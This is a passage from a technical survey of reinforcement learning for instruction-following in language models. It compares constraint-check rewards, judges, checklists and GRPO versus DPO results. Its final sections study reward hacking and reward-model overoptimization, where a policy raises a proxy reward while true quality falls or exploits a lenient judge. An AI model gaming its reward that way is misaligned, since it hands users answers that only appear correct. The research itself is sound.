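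When all the scores in a group are equal, they don't favor any rollout over another, so only the KL penalty, if the run has one, still acts on the policy. Such groups are common under an all-or-nothing reward when prompts are hard. If each rollout has a 1% chance of meeting every constraint, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. *MDP-GRPO* makes equal scores less common by varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, across a group's rollouts.

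### Partial credit or full marks only

Yamashita and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with the all-or-nothing reward and three times with the fractional one. On IFM5, a test set drawn from Pyatkin and colleagues' training data, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 27.1% to 56.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 57.1% with the fractional one. On MulDimIF, another set of prompts with multiple constraints, it rose from 57.3% to 88.3% and 89.1%, respectively. The differences between the rewards are no larger than the variation between training runs, so neither is clearly better.

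The choice between all-or-nothing and fractional rewards mattered more for a smaller model on a harder task. On MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B had to get the answer right and meet every constraint. In reasoning mode, it did both on 22.6% of problems after all-or-nothing training and 30.7% after fractional training. The model started at about 6%, so the all-or-nothing reward may have left many groups without any successes. With reasoning turned off, however, the all-or-nothing reward did slightly better, at 20.2% against 19.3%.

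Partial credit can also slow learning down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which reinforcing one answer has no direct effect on the others. An answer's logit, the internal score that determines its probability, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where V is the policy's average reward. The rate depends on how good the answer is and also on how common it already is. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers meet one of two constraints and earn 0.5, while 0.1% meet both and earn 1. The rest earn nothing. V is then 0.151, and the logit of the half-correct answers grows more than 100 times as fast as that of the fully correct ones. The policy fills up with half-correct answers and can stay there for a long time, because the update shrinks as the policy settles on one kind of answer.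 If half-correct answers earn 0, only the fully correct answers grow.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on pairs of IFBench constraints. When the model started out noticeably better at one of the two constraints, a reward of 0.5 per constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with a reward for meeting both, it could learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

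The starting probabilities alone don't determine the outcome, though. In some experiments with unequal constraints, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The simplified analysis also assumes exact updates, in which even a very rare success has some influence. In real training, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16, so with the all-or-nothing reward there is usually no success to reinforce.

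A programming task from Yamashita and colleagues shows both problems. A policy had to find a program that labels the numbers 1 to 60 by whether they are divisible by 3, by 11 or by both, with one check per number. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy never reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, even after 512,000 samples. With the fractional reward, only one of five training runs reached it. Partway through training, the policy trained with the fractional reward passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33, the one number in the range divisible by both. The reward can be nearly perfect even when the policy fails a constraint that contributes only a small part of it.

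Several methods try to keep the benefits of both rewards:

- **Scaled-down partial credit.** In one of their algorithms, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, give 1 for full success and otherwise the share of constraints met times a factor β. With β = 0.5, the four vaccine rollouts get advantages of +1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. The near misses are discouraged, but less than the worst answer.
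- **Credit for how close a miss was.** The *ScopeIF* (2026) method measures the size v of each violation and gives the failed constraint a score of exp(−αv), where α sets how quickly the score falls. If α is 1 and v is the excess length as a share of the limit, a 44-word answer to a 40-word prompt scores 0.90 and an 80-word answer scores 0.37. The final reward is layered so that meeting one more constraint always earns more than getting closer on the others.
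- **Comparing answers without adding up.** Yamashita and colleagues count one answer as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. In the vaccine group, A beats the other three, B and C each beat D, and the method leaves B and C unranked. It reached 61.3% on IFM5 and 90.1% on MulDimIF, ahead of both simple rewards. Its weakness is that a group gives no signal if every answer fails a different constraint.

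### Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

Developers can also avoid uninformative groups by filtering prompts by difficulty. The number of constraints is a poor guide to difficulty, since one awkward constraint can be harder than five easy ones. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty directly in *IFDECORATOR* by having a model attempt each prompt.

The IFDecorator data loop began with 21,000 instructions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a combination of code and judge checks marked each answer as a pass or a fail. The loop then did one of three things:

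1. If one to four of the eight answers passed, it kept the prompt for training.
2. If more than four passed, the prompt was too easy, so a language model added constraints and updated the checks to match.
3. If none passed, the prompt was too hard or contradictory, so the loop rebuilt it from the original instruction.

After five rounds, the loop had produced 7,324 prompts in the target range. The team discarded 10,772 others that still had no passing answer. It also removed prompts about mathematics, code and reasoning, because the checks couldn't verify that those answers were correct. That left 3,625 prompts for training.

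Guo and colleagues sampled five rollouts per prompt during training and rewarded only full success. A group of five has a 94% chance of containing both passes and failures if the pass rate is 50%, a 49% chance if it is 12.5%, and only a 5% chance if it is 1%. Larger groups help with hard prompts. At a 12.5% pass rate, a group of 16 has an 88% chance of containing both.

In an ablation, the team removed the filter for overly hard prompts to measure its effect on training. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 72.64 to 83.73. Without the filter, it reached 79.11, so the filter accounts for about 4.6 of the 11.1 points gained. The average over 12 general benchmarks barely changed, at 67.18 with the filter and 66.51 without.

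The ablation doesn't separate two possible causes, because prompts with no passing answer include both contradictory prompts and ones that are merely difficult. The filter uses the pass rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the prompts it keeps may still be too hard for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Because the filtering happens before training, some prompts can become too easy as the policy improves. Once a prompt's pass rate reaches 95%, only 23% of groups of five answers contain both passes and failures.

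### Adding a judge for constraints that code cannot test

VerIF, by Peng and colleagues, uses code to check hard constraints, which are those on length, format and keywords. It treats all others, such as those on style and content, as soft constraints and uses QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, to judge whether the answer meets them.

VerIF gives each answer two scores of either 0 or 1. The code score is 1 only if the answer meets every hard constraint, and the judge's score is 1 only if it meets every soft one. The reward is the average of the two, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A friendly answer that is two words too long gets 0.5, and so does a friendly answer that is far too long and missing its keywords. The reward is therefore coarser than the share of constraints met, especially since the 22,000 training prompts average 6.2 constraints each.

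The team trained an early version of Tülu 3 with different parts of the reward removed. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, on the third turn of Multi-IF's multilingual conversations, and on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
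| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Removing the judge lowered scores the most, with CFBench falling to 59.0, below its level before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft, so the code-only reward did not cover most of what the prompts asked for. Using the judge instead of code for the hard constraints lowered each benchmark score by only two or three points. In a pilot test, the judge was especially unreliable on keyword and length constraints, perhaps because language models count poorly.

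Leaving the hard constraints unchecked lowered the score by 8.3 points on IFEval, which consists entirely of constraints that code can test. But it gave the best CFBench score, 73.0 against 72.0 for full VerIF, although a one-point difference may be noise. Either way, the evidence for checking hard constraints comes from IFEval and, to a lesser extent, Multi-IF.

The judge also takes a lot of compute. Scoring one batch with QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and a policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, 52.7 on Multi-IF and 70.0 on CFBench.

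### Checklist rewards

VerIF's judge evaluates all the soft constraints together and gives one verdict, whereas a checklist reward checks each requirement separately. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from checklist feedback in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* and wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests.

Small models first answered each request, with varying success. A larger model then read those answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned each into a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The same large model judged each answer, giving it 25 scores from 0 to 100 on every question, which were averaged to reduce noise. Where a program could check the requirement exactly, its result, 0 or 100, was averaged with the judge's score. The answer's final score was the average over all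 questions, weighted by importance.

Training on these scores raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average Hard Satisfaction Rate on FollowBench from 71.4 to 75.3 and its InFoBench score from 78.1 to 84.1. The checklist seems to contribute to these gains, since training on the same judge's scores without a checklist lowered FollowBench to 70.3 and InFoBench to 76.1. Training with Skywork, a leading preference model, raised InFoBench to 82.0 but lowered FollowBench to 69.5.

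Judges may do better with checklists because each question is easier to answer. Dash and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B as a judge on constraints with known correct verdicts. It accepted only 48% of the answers that met every constraint when it judged whole answers at once, but it recognised 87% of the constraints that an answer had met when it judged them one at a time. Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit in training, where replacing their judge's list of specific questions with a single question lowered IFEval accuracy from 83.73 to 79.48.

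Averaging also reduces the effect of random mistakes. Dash and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average score is at most 1/(4K), or 0.25 for one question and 0.05 for five. However, an incomplete answer can still earn reward, and averaging doesn't help if the judge consistently accepts bad answers or the checklist leaves out a requirement.

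In their own experiments, the reward was the share of checklist items that the judge accepted. Training on this reward with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the IFEval accuracy of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, from 73.89 to 85.00. Training with exact programmatic checks raised it to 88.92. In shorter runs with the 20-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 82.41 with checklists written by a language model, 85.90 with the true list of constraints, and 87.20 with exact checks. This suggests that errors in the checklists account for about 3.5 points of the gap in the shorter runs, and errors in judging for about 1.3.

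### Training online or on preference pairs

Online training uses the scores described above to reward the policy's latest rollouts. Alternatively, the scores can be used to label pairs of answers as better and worse for training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without scoring new answers during training.

| Method | How verdicts become a score | Training |
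|---|---|---|
| IF-RLVR (Pyatkin and colleagues) | weighted sum over constraints | online, GRPO |
| IFDecorator (Guo and colleagues) | 1 only if every check passes | online, GRPO |
| VerIF (Peng and colleagues) | average of one code verdict and one judge verdict | online, GRPO |
| Checklist reward (Dash and colleagues) | share of items accepted by a judge | online, GRPO |
| Checklist feedback (Viswanathan and colleagues) | weighted average of judge and code scores | preference pairs, DPO |

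Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two answers per request from the starting model. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question, and labelled the answer with the higher overall score as the better one. Their results therefore show that checklists rank answers well, but don't show how a policy behaves when it can keep optimising against the checklist.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO using the same prompts and checks. Starting from a Tülu 3 model with no earlier preference training, GRPO reached 85.77 on IFEval and 28.6 on IFBench, while DPO reached 76.89 and 25.2. GRPO also scored higher when they started from a model already trained with DPO. The comparison is imperfect because the DPO pairs came from five other models, while GRPO used the policy's own answers. Good pairs were also hard to find because the five models met every constraint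 on only 6% to 26% of prompts, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones.

Guo and colleagues had the same problem even with the policy's own answers. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, but only 20% of prompts produced both a passing and a failing answer to pair. DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.64 to 71.53. Repeating the process over eight rounds with fresh answers brought the score back to 72.64, compared with 83.73 for online training.

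Viswanathan and colleagues' training also barely changed the same model's strict prompt-level score on IFEval, from 72.5 to 72.6, despite the clear gains on FollowBench and InFoBench. Their requests came from real conversations, whereas Guo and colleagues added IFEval-style constraints to theirs, so the training data probably explains part of the difference.

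## How accuracy changes when models are trained on constraint checks

When the reward is a constraint check, accuracy on the constraint types used in training can exceed 90%. Accuracy on new types usually rises too, but it stays much lower and depends far more on how developers build the training prompts. Few papers report reward and held-out accuracy at each training step, so most of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after training.

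### Small gains in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues published the first of these results in November 2024. Their constraint prompts used only IFEval's 25 types, so IFEval measured accuracy on constraints the model had been trained on. To measure accuracy on held-out constraints, they wrote IFEval-OOD, a predecessor of IFBench that has 52 types not in IFEval.

| Tülu 3 model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFEval-OOD before | IFEval-OOD after |
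|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| 70B | 82.6 | 83.2 | 26.4 | 27.8 |

The gains mean that the smaller model passed about seven more of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the larger one about three more. The constraint reward may not have caused these gains. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the team dropped the constraint prompts, which had helped little in early runs, and trained on mathematics alone, but the IFEval score still rose from 85.0 to 86.0.

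Training on the checks could raise IFEval accuracy above the 8B figure. Some runs reached 84.8, but those models tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and the team chose its final checkpoint for its combined performance on mathematics and IFEval.

The gap between trained and held-out constraints existed before reinforcement learning. Earlier, the 8B model had been trained to imitate example answers, including a synthetic set written for constraint following. When the team removed the synthetic sets, accuracy on familiar constraints (IFEval) fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while accuracy on new ones (IFEval-OOD) barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0.

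### A larger run with more constraint types

In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same 8B model, as it was just before its reinforcement learning. They added 29 new constraint types to IFEval's 25, put several constraints in each prompt, and used GRPO instead of PPO. A typical run took 2,000 steps, or about a day on eight GPUs.

This run, described earlier, raised IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. The numbers in the paper's introduction differ slightly, partly because they use the finished Tülu 3 model as the baseline instead of the model the run started from.

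Training raised accuracy by 19.1 points on IFBench and 11.1 points on IFEval, but the model had much more room to improve on IFBench. Training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval but only 26% on IFBench. By that measure, less than half of the improvement carried over to the new constraint types in IFBench.

The gains also differ a lot between kinds of constraint:

| Benchmark | Constraint category | Before | After | Gain |
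|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Upper and lower case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
| IFEval | Detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 16.1 |
| IFEval | Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 20.7 |
| IFBench | Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| IFBench | Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |

On IFEval, all four categories finished near the maximum score and within ten points of each other, while the IFBench categories stayed well below it. Counting improved least, even though the new training constraints included counting tasks. Word-level constraints improved most, by 41 points, but Yoon and colleagues found in their own runs that answers lost the most quality on these constraints, so part of the gain may come from answers with little content.

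### Which training prompts help with new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data in several ways to find out what causes the gains in held-out accuracy. They report most of these results as curves, with few exact numbers.

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, but training on prompts with up to five or six gave better results on both benchmarks than limiting them to the benchmark's maximum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons. Harder prompts may keep producing a mix of better and worse rollouts for longer, which GRPO needs, or the policy may benefit from practicing more constraints in each prompt.

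In another set of runs, the team trained models on all 29 new constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 types from IFEval. IFEval accuracy was highest with all 25 included, while IFBench accuracy depended much less on that number. Adding a benchmark's own constraint types therefore mostly improves the score on that benchmark, although a larger and more varied set of types helped on new constraints overall.

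**Ranges of values.** Most constraints contain a number or another variable, such as the N in "at most N sentences". The team compared three ways of choosing these values:

- the same range in training and testing
- a wider training range that includes the test range
- a disjoint range, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing

Policies trained on the disjoint range, which excludes the test values, had lower IFEval accuracy throughout training than those trained on the matching or wider range. A policy can therefore learn a constraint partly through the particular values it has practised, and do worse on the same constraint with other values. The wider range did as well as the matching range and often better. Because the wider range includes the test values, this result is evidence that varied practice helps, but not that a policy can extrapolate to values it has never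 seen.

The team also left one category of constraint out of training at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval accuracy most. Removing case or format constraints barely affected it, and accuracy stayed at 89.65.

This is weak evidence that training on length and keyword constraints teaches a model to format its answers. The starting model already met 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of case constraints, so it had little room to improve on either, but it met only 68.6% of length constraints. Length and keywords, the two categories that mattered most, also had the largest gains in the full run, as one would expect even if training on one category did not improve accuracy on the others.

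### Single-turn and multi-turn training

In the multi-turn versions of IFEval and IFBench, the model must rewrite a reply already in the conversation to meet a new constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn prompts, on multi-turn prompts and on a mixture of the two.

| Training data | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFEval, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
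|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

On IFEval, which tests constraints used in training, single-turn training worked best on single-turn prompts and multi-turn training worked best on multi-turn prompts. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, training on a mixture of the two worked best in both formats, and it beat single-turn training by 8.9 points on single-turn prompts. Presenting constraints in different formats seems to help a model follow new ones, much as training on a wider variety of constraints does, but this result comes from only one model.

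Multi-turn training improved single-turn accuracy much less than single-turn training did. The model scored 31.3 on single-turn IFBench before training. Multi-turn training raised that score by 3.4 points, while single-turn training raised it by 14.6.

### Starting from a base model or an assistant

Most of these runs start with a model that has learned to act as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, which they couldn't score before training because those models have no chat format.

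| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (assistant) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (assistant) | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 (assistant) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| OLMo 2 (base) | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

In all three families, the base model finished slightly lower on IFEval but higher on IFBench, where it led by 9.5 points for the Llama pair (Tülu 3 is a Llama model with further training), 7.8 for Qwen and 2.0 for OLMo.

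The table also shows that IFEval scores predict held-out accuracy poorly. The Tülu and OLMo assistants both finished at 44.6 on IFBench, although their IFEval scores were almost 18 points apart.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' better results on new constraints to reasoning. The prompt format for the base models encouraged them to reason before answering, with a limit of 10,240 tokens instead of the 2,048 in the standard setup. The base models were also trained without a KL penalty. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the comparison doesn't show that a base model is in itself a better starting point.

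*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model, provides some support for the reasoning explanation. Instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems than when it started from the model before that stage. The advantage was largest on AdvancedIF, the benchmark with the most complex instructions in the team's tests.

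A high IFBench score doesn't make the base-trained models useful assistants. The Qwen model, which was trained on little besides constraints after pretraining, solved only 15.3% of GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the Tülu model after the same kind of training.

### Online training against DPO and rejection sampling

In the full results from Pyatkin and colleagues, online training with GRPO has a much larger advantage over DPO on trained constraints than on held-out ones.

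| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after imitation only | none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

Models trained with GRPO score 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval than models trained with DPO. On IFBench, the gap is 3.4 points for the first starting model and 1.3 for the second, or about ten and four of the benchmark's 300 prompts. Training the second starting model with DPO lowered its IFEval accuracy but raised its IFBench accuracy by 3.8 points.

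The run in the last row and the main run both used GRPO and the same starting model. Their IFEval scores are close, at 89.65 and 92.2, but their IFBench scores differ much more, at 30.6 and 44.6. A developer who checked only IFEval would have thought the two runs nearly equal.

The most likely cause is the training prompts. For a fair comparison with DPO, this GRPO run used the 31,751 prompts for which other models had produced both a passing and a failing answer. Among the prompts where those models met every constraint, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five, so the run probably included few of the prompts with many constraints that helped in the earlier experiments. This explanation is an inference, because the main run may also have differed in other ways, such as the amount of training.

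Guo and colleagues, whose DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model, also tried rejection sampling. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own answers that passed the checks, IFEval accuracy fell from 72.64 to 72.09, whereas online training reached 83.73.

They blame wasted data, since only 40% of prompts had a passing answer to train on, even after 64 attempts. An online policy can use some of the remaining prompts, because it may begin to pass ones it failed at the start. But the online reward also included a judge's verdicts and a separate check that the answer served the request, so the 11-point difference does not reflect the training method alone. The comparison also covers only IFEval, so it doesn't show whether the online advantage extends to new constraints.

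In a pilot test, Peng and colleagues gave two models up to 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct answer was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt. The models could already produce many of the right answers, and reinforcement learning only had to make those answers more common, which helps explain the large IFEval gains. Training may help less with constraints that a model almost never meets by chance.

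### Transfer to other kinds of instruction

Peng and colleagues developed VerIF, a method that combines code with a judge. Its training data covered five broad types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. After training, IFEval accuracy rose clearly for most constraint types, including some that the training data did not cover. The exceptions were constraints on how an answer starts or ends, and constraints on its language, where accuracy was already 100%. The types covered in training, such as length and keywords, gained more than the others.

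Accuracy also improved on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, which contained only single-turn prompts in English. For a Tülu 3 model that had first been trained by imitation, accuracy on Multi-IF's multilingual conversations rose from 67.3 to 79.4 on the first turn and from 50.9 to 65.2 on the second. On SysBench, which tests whether models obey a system prompt, its accuracy rose from 33.2 to 54.7. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved less, from 16.9 to 26.5 on SysBench.

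The gains in Guo and colleagues' runs are smaller on FollowBench's open-ended questions than on IFEval, which their training data resembled.

| Model | IFEval gain | FollowBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.09 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.22 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7.95 | 4.15 |

The FollowBench gain is between 37% and 52% of the IFEval gain in every case. The Llama model's accuracy rose on average, but it fell by 2.5 points on prompts with one constraint and rose by 12.3 points on prompts with five.

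Both methods include a judge in the reward. When Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on code checks alone, the results on judged benchmarks were much worse. The trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench.

ComplexBench shows where the transfer stops. These are averages over the five configurations, calculated from the published scores:

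| ComplexBench category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Lexical | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Semantic | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Utility | 57.7 | 51.4 |

Accuracy on format constraints, which most resemble the constraints used in training, improved in four of the five configurations. Accuracy on the other categories fell in all five. At least in utility, part of the decline comes from lower response quality rather than weaker adherence to constraints.

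The damage varied by model. Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode improved on six of the nine measures, while Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning improved on none. The stronger reasoning model may be better able to meet a constraint and still write a proper answer, but the two models differ in both size and reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

Training on specialised requirements can also improve accuracy on general ones. In *SciIF* (2026), reinforcement learning on constraints for scientific answers gave Qwen3-8B a higher strict IFEval score than either the original model or a version trained by imitation.

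### Reward curves and held-out accuracy

For a 2026 run, Chang and colleagues plotted training reward and IFBench accuracy side by side. They trained on 14,000 single-turn prompts, each with two to six constraints that code could check, and on 13,000 conversations, with criteria checked by code or a judge. An answer earned a reward only if it met every criterion. The team removed prompts that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model couldn't pass in four attempts.

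Training lasted 90 steps. Reward rose throughout and had not levelled off at the end, so the run stopped because it reached its planned length. Accuracy rose on all four instruction-following benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |

The run reduced failures almost evenly on the two benchmarks, by 42% on IFEval and 39% on IFBench. The 8B run of Pyatkin and colleagues reduced them by 59% on IFEval and 26% on IFBench. The newer model kept most of its gain, scoring 76.9 on IFBench after four further stages of training on other skills.

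The difference may arise because the newer model is much larger, had already been trained on reasoning, and was trained partly on judged conversations. IFBench may also not have been fully held out. The team used a language model to expand its pool of constraints, and some of the added constraints may resemble IFBench's types. The team removed benchmark questions from its training data by searching for overlapping text, which could miss the same constraint in different words.

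None of these runs shows a clear step after which reward keeps rising but held-out accuracy does not. In the value-range experiment, where the curves are available, the model trained on disjoint values trailed throughout training, so the gap came from the choice of prompts, not from training too long.

How fast reward rises is also a poor guide to final accuracy. Peng and colleagues plotted reward over the first 200 steps for several versions of their reward. It rose fastest when a judge checked every constraint, and slowest when code checked the hard constraints and nothing checked the rest. But the policy trained with only the judge finished lower on IFEval than the one trained with both code and a judge, as the previous section showed. The heights of the curves aren't directly comparable, because each reward measures something different. Still, the team suspects that the judge was easier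 to fit or exploit. If so, some of its extra reward came from answers that only appeared to meet the constraints.

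## Why a rising reward can stop tracking the intended behaviour

Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the proxy reward. This improves the answers only if the proxy ranks policies in roughly the same order as the true reward, a hypothetical score that captures everything the designers want. Several theoretical results describe when the two rankings differ and how much harm this does.

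### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

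If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ the true reward, moving from policy π to policy π′ looks like progress during training but makes the model worse.

Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. Here are invented scores for the three vaccine answers:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with the keyword | 1 | 1 |
| Good explanation without the keyword | 0.9 | 0.5 |
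| "Antibodies, antibodies." | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always gives the second answer earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.9. A policy that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time earns 0.6 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy reward, although 40% of its answers are useless. The proxy ranks the answers correctly but penalizes a missing keyword too heavily.

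Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that choose their actions with some probability, every pair is hackable unless one reward is trivial (it gives every policy the same score) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

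The same result holds for any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, one with room for small changes in every direction). Considering only policies with high proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't avoid it. But for a finite list of policies, under a mild condition, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition.

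The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which fits a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit. But it covers every possible policy, and a training run visits only a few of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair of rewards is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of an unhackable proxy is too restrictive, since a proxy qualifies only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. The theorem is a good reason not to trust any practical reward under unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't show how much optimisation is too much.

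### How far training can go before the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to systematically measure how a rising reward from a learned preference model can stop tracking the intended behaviour. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters as the reference. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO and tracked the rewards from both the smaller models and the reference model.

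The proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose, peaked and fell. The reference reward fitted the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and β_RL are constants fitted to the data. β_RL is not the KL coefficient β, which was zero in these runs. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

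The slope of the curve is α − β_RL log d − β_RL. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}-1\right).$$

With α = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, for example, the reference reward peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and the gain is back to zero by d = 12.2. With β_RL = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, with a gain of 3.1. In the experiments, α barely depended on the size of the proxy model and β_RL fell as the proxy grew, so training against a larger proxy could continue longer before the reference reward peaked. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is a rough measure of training time.

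Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the reference reward lags behind the proxy. One is random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks, but it never makes the true reward fall.

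"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in reference reward mainly to answers unlike those the preference model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the preference model may keep giving higher scores for length after the extra words stop helping. A KL penalty did not fix this in the paper's experiments. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would, but the reference reward at a given distance from that point was no higher. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

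Later work supports the general pattern and adds some detail. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference reward, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as

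$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

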